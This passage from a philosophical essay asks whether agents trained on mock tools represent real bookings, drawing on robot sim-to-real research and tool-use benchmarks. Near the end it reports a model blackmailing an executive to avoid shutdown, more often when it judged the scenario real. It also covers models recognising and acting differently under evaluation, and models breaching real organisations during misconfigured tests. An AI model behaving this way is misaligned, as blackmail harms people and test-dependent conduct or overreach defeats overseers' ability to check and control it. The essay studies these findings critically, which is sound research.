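Even if the row is a real object, it may not be a real *booking*. Chalmers allows that some virtual things, but not all, are also genuine examples of the ordinary kind. A virtual calculator is a calculator because it adds numbers correctly, which is all a calculator needs to do, but a virtual kitten isn't a kitten because a kitten has to be an animal.

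Bookings appear to belong with calculators, since a digital booking can still be real. A live reservation is often just an entry in a database. Philip Brey argued in 2003 that money and other institutional things can exist fully in virtual environments because they depend on people's agreement rather than physical material. If players of an online game agree to keep seats free for those who reserve them at a virtual banquet, a player with a reservation has a real booking for a virtual seat.

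But a calculator adds correctly whether or not anyone accepts the answer, whereas a booking depends on people's willingness to honour it. If two databases contained identical rows, with the same guest, dates and confirmation number, only the row that a hotel had agreed to honour would be a reservation. The other could become a reservation without any change to its data. For example, if the company whose 200 calls went to the practice server discovered the rows that evening, and the hotels agreed to treat them as reservations, 200 guests would be entitled to rooms.

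The sandbox program does part of what a hotel does. It prevents double bookings and can reject cancellations that break the rules. This falls short of honouring a booking, because the developer can delete the reservation by resetting the database when the episode ends, without breaking a promise to anyone. A real hotel that gives away a guest's room fails to meet an obligation to her. If she arrives to find the hotel overbooked and full, she still has a booking, which gives her grounds to complain.

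A mock booking is therefore better described as a real record than as a real booking. The general historical reading can count state B as correct both in the sandbox and with a live tool only if the state is about records, which exist in both, rather than about bookings that someone has promised to honour.

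## Robots trained in simulation

Robots that have practised only on simulated blocks, which have no actual weight, can go on to handle real ones. Engineers call this *sim-to-real transfer* and have measured how well it works and what improves it. Their results are a useful comparison for an agent that trains on mock tools and then books real rooms, though a mock booking, unlike a simulated block, is at least a real record.

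### The gap between simulated and real physics

Robots learn in simulators partly because reinforcement learning involves trying actions at random, which can damage a machine, and may need millions of attempts. But a controller that works in a simulator often fails on hardware. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) call the differences between simulation and reality that cause these failures the *reality gap*. Real parts bend, gears have some slack and surfaces wear. Real cameras produce richer and noisier images than simulated ones.

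Learning can widen the gap, because a *policy*, the network that turns sensor readings into movements, may come to depend on flaws in the simulator. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) note in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* that policies tend to exploit such flaws through behaviour infeasible in the real world.

Engineers have three main ways of closing the gap:

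- In *system identification*, they measure the real machine and adjust the simulator until the two behave alike.
- In *domain randomisation*, they vary the simulator's settings during training, so that the policy has to cope with many slightly different worlds.
- In *domain adaptation*, they use data from the real world to adapt what the network learned in simulation, often by training it further.

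### Averaging over many simulators

Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while they varied 95 settings, including the puck's mass and friction. The policy then worked on a real arm without further training. Their objective was to find the policy π that maximises

E<sub>μ∼ρ</sub> [ E<sub>τ∼p(τ|π,μ)</sub> [ r₀ + r₁ + … + r<sub>T−1</sub> ] ]

Here μ is one complete list of simulator settings, which the engineers draw from the distribution ρ. An attempt τ lasts T steps, with a reward r at each step. The inner average is the policy's expected total reward in one version of the simulator, and the outer average is over all the versions.

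Suppose a robot hand has to hold a block between finger and thumb and turn it. The force needed to hold the block is proportional to its mass divided by the friction of its surface, and equals 1 in the unvaried simulator. The hand can't turn the block if it squeezes with more than twice the necessary force. An attempt scores 1 if the force is between the necessary amount and twice that amount, and 0 otherwise.

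Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, multiplied masses by between 0.5 and 1.5, and friction by between 0.7 and 1.3. To keep the sums short, take only the four combinations of extremes, all equally likely:

| Mass | Friction | Forces that work | Reward for a constant force of 1.1 | Reward for tightening until the block stops slipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
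| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 to 1.43 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.38 to 0.77 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.14 to 4.29 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.15 to 2.31 | 0 | 1 |

A constant force of 1.1 scores perfectly in the unvaried simulator but averages 0.25 in the varied one, where no constant force averages more than 0.5. A policy that starts gently and tightens its grip until the slipping stops averages 1. A real block with a mass of 1.2 and friction of 0.9 needs a force of about 1.33. The adjusting policy can hold this block, which the constant force would drop, even though that combination of mass and friction is new to both policies.

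To adjust its grip, the policy needs an internal state that tracks how much force the block requires. That state tracks the ratio of mass to friction, because the reward is the same for a heavy, rough block and a light, smooth one that need the same force.

### What the robots did, and what real data they used

Tobin and colleagues applied randomisation to vision. They trained networks to locate objects on a table using crude computer-generated pictures with random colours and patterns on every surface. The networks' average error was about 1.5 centimetres on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation, and a robot using them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. The researchers used the 480 photographs of the table only for testing. However, most of the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of real images. Networks that started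 from random weights did nearly as well when trained on enough simulated pictures.

In 2018, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target position after another. Andrychowicz and colleagues report a median of 13 successful turns in a row on the real hand, compared with 50, the maximum, in simulation. A policy trained without randomising the simulator's settings managed a median of 0 on the real hand. Randomisation increased the simulated experience the policy needed from three years to about 100. The real data consisted of a few minutes of recorded finger movements, which the team used to set 264 parameters in the simulator.

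A year later, OpenAI's robot hand manipulated a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, began with a simulator based on measurements of the real hand and automatically widened the range of each setting whenever the policy performed well enough. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the hand to turn them. In six of ten trials, the best policy did enough to solve a cube needing 15 face rotations, and in two it did enough to solve one needing 26. The cube in those trials had internal sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the figures fell to two and zero.

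Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, relied much more on measurement. Their drone, Swift, raced three human champions and won 5 of 9, 4 of 7 and 6 of 9 races. The team used recordings of real flights to model the aerodynamic forces on the drone. They then flew it for about 50 seconds more, recorded the errors in the simulator's predictions and in the drone's estimates of its own position, and added models of those errors to the simulator. The team then trained the policy further in the updated simulator, so the real flights changed the simulated rewards but did not supply any rewards directly.

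Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomise the drone's dynamics when they trained their system, Swift. In simulated tests with noisier sensing or more realistic aerodynamics, a policy trained with randomisation couldn't finish a lap. They concede that comparing it with Swift, which was tuned on real data, isn't entirely fair. When they gave the other methods the same data about sensing errors, those methods improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

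Researchers still randomise their simulations. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes multiplying the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by factors from 0.3 to 3, and adding noise to its readings and movements. *DexMani* (2026), on rotating objects in a robot hand, describes varying colours, lighting and camera positions, and transferring the policy to the real robot without further training there.

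Engineers can also replace hand-written physics with a *learned world model*, a network trained on recordings to predict what will happen next. Swift's error models are a limited version of this. Real forces influence which movements earn a reward if the recordings come from real machines, but a world model trained on recordings from another simulator only adds a second layer of simulation.

### Three answers about content

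The policy that controls OpenAI's robot hand has a memory that carries information from one moment to the next. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell from this memory, in 80 per cent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although the policy had never received the block's size as an input. If the same pattern of activity occurs when the hand holds a real block, the pattern could be about a simulated size, a real size, or something that simulated and real blocks have in common.

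The narrow historical reading favours the simulated size, a number in the physics program, because only such numbers affected the rewards. But the policy trained on hundreds of machines, each with its own settings. As with the copies of the booking database, a defender of this reading would have to include the sizes in all those programs and exclude the size of the real block. On this reading, the state also can't help explain how the hand keeps hold of a real block, because the program is no longer running.

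The case for content about real quantities is stronger here than it was for the booking agent, because real hotels had no effect on that agent's rewards. If the hand's motors had been weaker, the recordings would have been different, the engineers would have adjusted the simulator to match, and other movements would have earned the reward. But OpenAI's 264 parameters described the hand's joints and motors, not the block. Calibration is therefore better evidence that some of the policy's states represent the real hand than that others represent real blocks. And if a state represents a real block's size, it was never correct in training, because no real block was there.

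Success in the real world can also shape a robot's internal states directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, readings from the robot's body and records of its actions. They think some internal states persist in these models because those states help choose actions that have the right effect on the world. OpenAI's hand has no states shaped in this way, and is linked to real blocks through the engineers who wrote and tuned the simulator.

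The remaining answer is that the state is about a structure common to simulation and reality. Mass is a simpler example than size. A real block's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass, and the simulator calculates a simulated block's movement by the same rule, using a stored number in place of mass. A state could be about whatever quantity plays this role, and could then be correct both in training and on the real hand, as state B can be with mock and live tools on the general historical reading.

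Shea's condition that a correlation should hold for a single reason gives this answer some support. A program makes the simulated block accelerate slowly, but not the real one. Still, the engineers wrote the program that way because real objects behave like that. This defence doesn't cover everything in the simulator. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the simulated block random pushes to stand in for effects they hadn't modelled. If a state came to track those pushes, it might have nothing to track on the real hand.

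### What randomisation adds

A policy trained in one unvaried simulator might succeed because of almost any feature of that simulator. Akkaya and colleagues trained a vision network on unvaried simulated images of the cube, and its error in estimating the cube's orientation was about 4 degrees on simulated images and about 129 degrees on real ones. A network trained with randomisation had a slightly larger error on simulated images, 6.5 degrees, but an error of only 7.8 degrees on real ones. The first network had evidently learned to use features that real images lack. Randomisation makes such features unreliable, so training favours internal states that track what stays the same when the simulator's settings change.

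Varying the simulator's settings also makes it useful for the policy to keep track of its surroundings. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a policy without memory learned the block task as well as one with memory when the settings were fixed, but that memory helped when they varied. On the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 successful turns, compared with 3.5 for the one without it.

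Akkaya and colleagues looked for this information directly by trying to tell, from the memory of four block-turning policies, whether the simulated block was larger or smaller than average. Guessing would be right half the time. They were right 68, 75, 79 and 83 per cent of the time, going from the policy trained with the narrowest randomisation to the one trained with the widest. We would expect this rise if the common-structure answer were right, but the policies with wider randomisation had also trained for longer.

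The results for mass were much weaker. With the Rubik's cube policy, the researchers could tell a heavy cube from a light one only 50 to 60 per cent of the time. They suggest that mass matters less than size for this task. If so, the policy's states depend on what the task requires and may not match the quantities in a physics textbook. In the grip example, the state was about the ratio between mass and friction rather than either one alone, and real blocks have this ratio as well as simulated ones.

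The policy may not use all the information in its memory. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory partway through a simulated trial, the policy took longer to make its next move and then sped up again. This suggests that the policy uses its memory, but erasing everything can't show which information it uses. A better test, like the one on Othello-GPT, would be to change only the pattern that corresponds to the block's size and check whether the fingers move as they would for a larger block.

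Randomisation is also limited as evidence for a common structure, because engineers can vary only what they have thought of. Every version of the 2018 simulator treated surfaces as rigid and left out the screw holes in the hand, which sometimes caught the edge of an object on the real hand. The simulated worlds may therefore share mistakes, and a state that tracks what they have in common may only partly fit the real world. The drop from 50 turns to 13 roughly indicates how much was missing.

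Swift shows that a policy can transfer without randomised dynamics if engineers measure the real system carefully enough. But successful transfer doesn't guarantee that a policy represents every condition it can handle. Swift's control network lacks the kind of memory OpenAI's hand has, so it can't build up an estimate of air resistance during a race. It may just have learned movements that suit one drone on one track. The common-structure answer is more convincing for the hand, where a state varies with the block being held and the policy adjusts to that block.

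### Where the comparison with bookings fails

To hold a real block, a robot needs the correct rule connecting force, mass and movement, and a simulation can share that rule with reality because a block has its mass whether or not anyone recognises it. A reservation, however, depends on a hotel's commitment to keep a room free. Mock and live booking services follow the same rule for turning a call into a record, but the guest also needs the hotel to act on that record, and an ordinary mock tool does not simulate that step.

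Developers could also simulate the guest's arrival, with a clerk who usually honours the reservation but sometimes gives the room away. The simulated clerk would not have made a real promise, just as a simulated block has no real weight. But if a stored number can play the role of the block's mass, it is hard to see why a simulated clerk couldn't play the role of one who keeps a promise. A richer simulation might therefore give an agent states about whatever gets the guest into a room. If so, agents trained on simpler mock tools would lack such states because of what those tools leave out, not because of a limit on simulation in general.

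Simulated tools would still differ from simulated physics, because people can change their undertakings. A hotel can rewrite its cancellation policy overnight, or refuse a booking because an AI agent made it. Gravity is the same whether a robot or a person does the lifting. Robots do face other changes. When Akkaya and colleagues tried the 2018 policy again, it averaged 4 successful turns instead of 18.8, presumably because the hand and its surroundings had changed. But the engineers could measure the new hand and update the simulator. How a hotel treated its guests last month is a less reliable guide to what it will decide next month.

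The two kinds of system also get different evidence. Suppose a block is four times as likely to slip in the first second if it is heavy than if it is light. If the odds were even beforehand, a slip raises the odds that the block is heavy to 4 to 1. Now suppose a mock tool copies a live one exactly. The word "confirmed" is equally likely from either, so the calculation is

odds of a live tool after "confirmed" = odds before × 1

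and a thousand confirmations would leave the odds where they started.

A perfect physics simulator would be as hard for a robot to tell from reality as a perfect simulated tool would be for a software agent. Engineers also deliberately remove some of the evidence that could help a robot tell them apart. Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld the hand's touch-sensor readings from the policy because they were too difficult to simulate, and *DexMani* reduces touch to whether there is contact. In practice, though, text is much easier to copy than physics. The robot also has an easier task, since it only needs to detect that one block is heavier than the last, without recognizing that it has left the simulator. A booking agent may receive no input before the conversation ends that shows whether it reserved a real room or only added a row to a database.

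### A hardware test for booking agents

All these robot projects tested their systems on real equipment, and OpenAI's results show why simulated scores aren't a substitute. In the 2019 block task, a policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained with automatically widened ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. Anyone who chose between them by simulated score would have picked the policy that did worse on the real hand. A developer who tests a booking agent on a second mock service takes the same risk, even if the agent has never seen that service.

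The equivalent of a hardware test would be to have the agent book real rooms and then check with the hotels through a separate channel, such as by telephone. Even this would only establish that the hotel has a record of the booking. Somebody would have to turn up to find out whether the hotel honours it, so a failure may take weeks to appear, rather than the seconds it takes to see a robot drop a cube.

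OpenAI learned a good deal from ten trials per policy because the hand failed often, but a booking agent may fail rarely. If 3 per cent of its confirmed bookings never reach the hotel, there is about a 74 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰) that ten live bookings will reveal no problem. The developer would need 99 bookings for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one failure, which would cost nearly $24,000 at $240 a room. The developer could save most of that money by cancelling refundable rooms after the telephone call, but wouldn't then learn whether the hotels would have let the guests in.

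## What tests of tool-using agents show

Recent tests of tool-using agents mostly don't include such a hardware test. Many measure how well a skill carries over from one simulation to another. Others bring in real people or live websites, but don't check a purchase or booking with the seller.

### From one set of mock tools to another

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, using the same group-comparison method as in the booking example. A larger model invented 15,096 tasks, each with its own small set of tools, and a language model played both the tools and the customer. The instructions left out details that only the customer knew, so the agent had to ask for them. Another model then judged each attempt:

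reward = rule factor × (share of subgoals reached + share of necessary questions asked) ÷ 2

The rule factor is 0 if the agent did something the task prohibited, and 1 otherwise. An agent that reached three of four subgoals and asked one of two necessary questions would score (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or about 0.63. It would score 0 if it had also rebooted a server against instructions.

The trained models averaged 42.9 and 46.3 per cent on seven sets of tests with unfamiliar tools. Standard models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters from the same family, Qwen3, averaged 30.6 and 36.0 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 maths and search problems averaged 31.7 per cent.

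On the airline tests, the original 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time. Training on maths and search problems alone raised this to 22.0, and adding the mock tools raised it to 34.5. But when Lyu and colleagues put every detail into the training instructions, so that the agent never had to question the customer, the figure was 22.0 again. Most of the benefit on these tests therefore seems to have come from practice at finding out what the customer wanted. On another group of tests, the same change lowered the score less, from 42.6 to 39.1. Finding out what customers want would help with real customers too, but it's a different ability from knowing whether a booking exists.

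The tools in these tests ran on simulated data, and in the customer-service tests another language model played the customer, although Lyu and colleagues describe the tests as real-world. Three further sets of tests used Google Search, the only live service. In those, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the comparison model of the same size by 1.2 to 12.0 points. These results are weak evidence about the mock tools, because a search doesn't change anything outside the conversation and the training also included some maths and search problems. Shi and colleagues also tested their agents on simulated tools.

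In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied which features of practice environments make this kind of transfer work. They trained 849 models, in four sizes, on different selections from 458,752 invented tasks. The tasks drew on 64 apps with a total of 10,472 functions, about 60 per cent of which wrote data. The models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, because running reinforcement learning for every setting would have cost too much.

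Szot and colleagues varied the number of apps (A), the tasks per app (T), the starting databases per task (S) and the amount of irrelevant data in each database (D). They then fitted a formula for how well a model of a given size would do on new tools:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

As before, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the remaining letters are constants. The first factor sets a ceiling, and the second determines how quickly a model approaches it as the number of tasks per app grows. The formula was fitted without the runs that used the most computing. Its predictions for those runs were off by 0.0285 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that counted only the total number of tasks.

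Two training mixtures each contained 32,768 tasks but differed in variety. The first used 32 apps (A), 1,024 tasks per app, one database per task (S) and a D of 2, so A × S × D was 64 and its base-2 logarithm was 6. The second used 64 apps, 128 tasks per app, four databases per task and a D of 4, which gives a product of 1,024 and a logarithm of 10. After training on the second mixture, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 45.0 per cent of AppWorld's harder tasks, compared with 38.4 per cent after the first and 14.7 per cent before any of this training. With 27 billion parameters, the two mixtures led to almost the same success rates, 74.1 and 73.8 per cent.

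The gains from variety fit the view that varied practice favours general content. But Szot and colleagues ran all their tool-use experiments in simulated environments, so their formula predicts success in other simulations.

### Real people in place of simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the mock tools but replaced the simulated customer with real people. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from *τ-bench*, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with the models. Simulated customers tend to give all their information at once and to stay polite when things go wrong. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. An agent trained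 with such customers may be badly prepared for people who give few details at first, such as someone who types only "need to change my flight".

The participants also rated whether the agent had done what they asked. They called the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the attempts that the grader scored 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 per cent of those it scored 1. These disagreements weaken a generous form of the historical reading, according to which stopping earned a reward in training because the agent had given the customer what she wanted. But the participants were role-playing and could have been wrong about what the database contained. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of *τ-bench*'s tasks and rewards also contain errors.

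Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks. They had first run the agent on each task five times with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks at each level of success from zero to five out of five. This selection set the simulated average at 50 per cent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, which seems close to the simulated average.

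However, the average hides large errors in opposite directions. Where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. Where it had succeeded in three of the five, it managed only 39.0 per cent. Seshadri and colleagues measure this with a calibration error:

error = sum over levels of (share of attempts at that level × |success with people − success with simulated customers|)

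The gap was 15.1 percentage points. Chance probably explains part of it on the hardest tasks. An agent that can complete a task 20 per cent of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks looked harder than they were. This effect doesn't explain the drop from 60 to 39 per cent on the easier tasks.

In both studies, the customers were real people, but the orders and flights existed only in *τ-bench*'s databases. The results show that simulated conversations can mislead developers, but they don't show how an agent would treat a real reservation.

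### From copied websites to live ones

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) used a coding agent to copy existing websites, including their databases. They trained two small models on successful attempts at tasks on 97 of the copies. The final test was 220 tasks on other, live websites. Success rose from 13.2 to 20.5 per cent for one model and from 11.4 to 24.6 per cent for the other. Training on an existing collection of web-agent data raised the second model's score almost as much, to 24.1 per cent, but lowered the first model's to 11.4 per cent.

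Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots, as long as the simulated site reproduces the real one's functions and changes of state. This is plausible for one of their examples, sorting flats by price. But their software for generating and checking practice tasks excludes payments and logins, so their evidence doesn't cover the point at which a booking becomes binding on a hotel. In the tests on live sites, a language model judged each attempt from a record of what the agent did, without access to the sites' databases.

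In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether practice on a replica of a website helps a model use the real one. They built replicas of four sites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub), trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's attempts on the replicas, and tested it on the live sites. Combined success rose from 73.4 to 83.4 per cent, with gains on every site, even though the live sites had advertisements, delays and different layouts. The comparison model had trained on only a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so some of the ten-point gain may come from extra training of any kind rather than from the replicas' likeness to the originals.

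The live test left out irreversible steps. The agent normally asks the user for permission before it pays or submits a form, but no user was present, so the test software replied that the agent should continue without taking that step. The test could therefore show whether the agent had learned to navigate Apple's website, but not whether it could buy a laptop there.

Fara-1.5's main training data also differ between live websites and synthetic copies. Awadallah and colleagues prohibited the stronger model from creating accounts or taking other irreversible actions on live sites, but let it send emails and complete bookings on synthetic ones. Since Fara-1.5 reads a shortened web address at every step, it could in principle learn to finish tasks at some addresses and stop before the irreversible step at others. If such an agent were later found to be more careful on live sites, experimenters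 would have to rule out this explanation before concluding that it knew which bookings were real.

### What transfer shows about content

If an agent trained on a mock tool succeeds with a live tool that has exactly the same interface, its success is no evidence about the content of its states. The agent will act the same way whatever those states are about, as it did when only the address changed.

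Transfer is more informative when a skill still works after the interface changes. The models that Szot and colleagues trained had to look up functions they had never used before, and Awadallah and colleagues' model had to handle pages that differed from the replicas. An agent that had only learned to stop at one string in one format would do badly on such tests. When an agent does well, the best explanation is probably that some of its states track something the systems share, such as whether a request has gone through. A defender of the narrow historical reading can still say that these states are about the training environments, and that they are wrong about other systems but still useful there. That becomes harder to believe with each new system on which they work.

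The systems may still share only fairly superficial features. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares two forms of reinforcement learning on synthetic websites, one of which first verifies that the sites work properly. On outside tests, the new method, including this verification, added 6.2 points on WebArena-style tasks, 14.2 on WebShop and 16.5 on MiniWoB++, another set of web tasks. The two largest gains came on the tests that shared more structure with the training sites. We would expect this pattern if the agents had mainly learned a kind of interface. But "structure" could also include how one step depends on another, which a good general representation would track too. WebArena and WebShop are themselves simulations, as *TimeWarp* (2026) points out.

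Developers can make a generated site messier so that its agents depend less on superficial features. *WebForge* (2026) describes adding pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, along with text and images from real sites such as Booking.com. This is domain randomisation applied to websites, and it has the same limit, because a booking made on the site still doesn't reserve a real room, even if pop-ups make it harder to complete.

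Lyu and colleagues' results pose a more serious problem for treating transfer as evidence of shared content. On the general historical reading, a state from training can apply to a new system if "confirmed" goes with a successful booking for the same reason in both. The practice tools in Lyu and colleagues' study had no bookings table. A language model wrote the tools' replies, and a judge gave credit for subgoals that the agent appeared to have reached. In the later tests, programs changed records and the grader checked them. The skill transferred even though the reasons differed, so successful transfer can't show that the reasons are the same.

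An average success rate mostly covers cases in which the message, the record and the outcome agree, so researchers could learn more from tests that separate them. Suppose an agent can use two live booking services and can look up reservations with either. One returns "confirmed" but loses a third of its bookings, and the other returns only "Thanks, see you on Friday" and loses none. An agent whose states track the familiar message would keep using the first service, while one whose states track records would look them up, find some missing and switch to the second. To find out whether the agent tracked anything beyond the record, researchers would also need a case in which the hotel kept the record but gave away the room.

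### Acting differently when a scenario seems real

Differences in how an agent behaves with mock and live tools could reveal more than similarities. Suppose an agent accepts "confirmed" from a booking tool it takes to be a mock, but calls the hotel when it takes the tool to be live. If nothing else has changed, some internal state must distinguish the two cases. On the dispositional reading, this difference bears directly on content, because the agent needs the hotel's answer before it stops only when it takes the tool to be live.

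The distinction could lie outside state B, though. A pilot in a flight simulator may attempt a landing she would never risk in an aircraft. Her idea of altitude is the same in both, and she acts differently because she believes she is in a simulator. Likewise, an agent might have one idea of a booking and a separate state about whether the current booking matters. That would still be an important result, because treating something as only practice seems to require some idea of what it is practice for. As with the brain in a vat, that idea would have to come from outside the simulation, probably from human text.

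Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether the company's model Claude Opus 4 would resort to blackmail. The model managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. In one version, Anthropic told the model to work out in its reasoning whether the situation was a test or real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

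The difference is large, but every run was a simulation, so the comparison is between two things the model said, not between simulated and real outcomes. The runs were also grouped by the model's own reasoning rather than assigned by the researchers, and the same reasoning may have led to the blackmail.

Suppose the model blackmails the executive in 60 per cent of runs in which its reasoning dwells on the shutdown and in 5 per cent of the others, whatever it concludes about the test. If 90 per cent of the "real" runs dwell on the shutdown but only 3 per cent of the "test" runs do, the rates would be:

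- "real" runs: 0.90 × 60 + 0.10 × 5 = 54.5 per cent
- "test" runs: 0.03 × 60 + 0.97 × 5 = 6.65 per cent

These invented figures are close to Anthropic's, even though the model's conclusion has no effect on what it does in the example. The example matters even if it is unlikely. The comparison still has some value because a causal effect remains the simplest explanation, but testing that explanation requires changing the suspected cause.

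### Looking for the distinction inside the model

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's tendency to recognise, or to say, that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately. The researchers gave models 200 prompts from real conversations and 200 from evaluations, and used linear probes to look for differences in the models' internal activity. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random evaluation prompt above a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. In every model, the probe on the best layer scored above 0.7. Models with a clearer internal distinction also tended to say more often that they were being tested.

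A probe of this kind may only detect wording that resembles an exam question, which is common in evaluation prompts but unusual in people's messages to a chatbot. The UK's AI Security Institute addresses part of this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) by using records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, a programming agent, as examples of real use. This lets it separate suspicion of being tested that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the environment. A request to book 40 rooms under one surname might look like a test even when a real customer makes it. A server that answers instantly and lists only invented hotels is a better clue that the tool is simulated.

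Altering the internal state provides stronger evidence than detecting it. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used linear probes to detect and manipulate evaluation awareness. For example, in a 2025 experiment, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it was being tested but not in ordinary use. After they added a pattern to its internal activity, the model wrote code as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

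Hua and colleagues calculated that pattern from the original model, before they taught it to behave differently. So the model could already distinguish being tested from being in use, and the later training connected that distinction to a new habit. Because they taught the habit deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that models ordinarily act on the distinction. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence that models do. Suppressing internal features associated with recognising tests made some kinds of misbehaviour more common in that model.

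Being tested is different from using a mock tool, though. A company can test an agent on live bookings, and an ordinary customer's request can go to a practice server by mistake, as with the 200 misrouted calls. A model might represent that someone is grading its work without representing anything about whether a hotel will hold a room.

To study the second distinction, researchers could find the pattern in a booking agent that separates mock from live tools, then alter it while leaving the conversation unchanged. If the agent then telephoned the hotel more often but gave the same report after the same checks, the simplest explanation would be that it had one idea of a booking and a changed view of the stakes. If it reported "the test system has recorded this" instead of "your room is booked", that would be better evidence that it had distinct states for simulated and real outcomes. The evidence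 would be stronger if altering the pattern also changed how the agent dealt with a missing reservation, because the alteration could easily change the report alone.

### What a model's own statement is worth

Asking the agent whether the booking is real may be unreliable, even though it is simpler. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that we have no reliable one-to-one mapping between how a model represents its situation, how it describes that situation and how it acts. It cites Needham and colleagues, who found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. A model can therefore label real use as a test, or act on a distinction that it never mentions.

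A model's statements about whether a scenario is real can also come from the wording of the prompt. Anthropic's prompt told the model to decide whether it was in a test or in reality, so it had to write one or the other, even if it would not otherwise have considered the question. Once the model has written "this is real", that sentence becomes part of the text it continues, and it may act accordingly without having held any view beforehand.

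An agent's statement that a booking is real does not settle whether "booked" in its reasoning is about a hotel's room or a practice record. If training on mock tools shaped the agent's use of both "booked" and "real", "this booking is real" might mean only that the row is in the right table. Taking the statement at face value assumes that the agent's words have their ordinary meaning, which is part of what we are trying to establish. The words may well have that meaning because of the agent's earlier training on human text, but then the evidence for real-world content is that earlier training, and the statement adds little to it.

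### A test that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

Suppose the models had practised only on simulated targets, and that in each case some internal state led a model to treat its attempt as successful. On the narrow historical reading, that state was about a practice target, so it was mistaken even though the model had breached a real organisation. On the general historical reading, it was about gaining access to whatever system the model's tools addressed, so it was correct both during practice and in these real breaches.

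If success depends on the models' present surroundings, the dispositional reading gives the same verdict as the general one, because the systems the models reached belonged to real organisations. If it depends on their *normal* surroundings, the verdict depends on what was normal for these models. If testing was normal, their states were about test targets and were mistaken, whereas if work for customers was normal, their states were about real systems and were correct. Deployment functions favour the first answer, because the staff running the evaluations wanted to learn how the models would do against test targets and did not want to breach anyone's systems.

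The models could also have inherited content from human text. A model might have had an ordinary idea of an organisation's computer system and correctly represented that it had got into one, but wrongly taken the task to be an exercise. It would then have understood what a breach was but misjudged its situation. Another model might have recognised that the target was real and carried on. Investigators can't tell these two apart from the breach alone, because both models could have taken exactly the same steps. They could compare what the models wrote at the time, but for the reasons above they would learn more by altering the internal distinction between test and reality in a safe copy of the task and seeing whether the model stopped.
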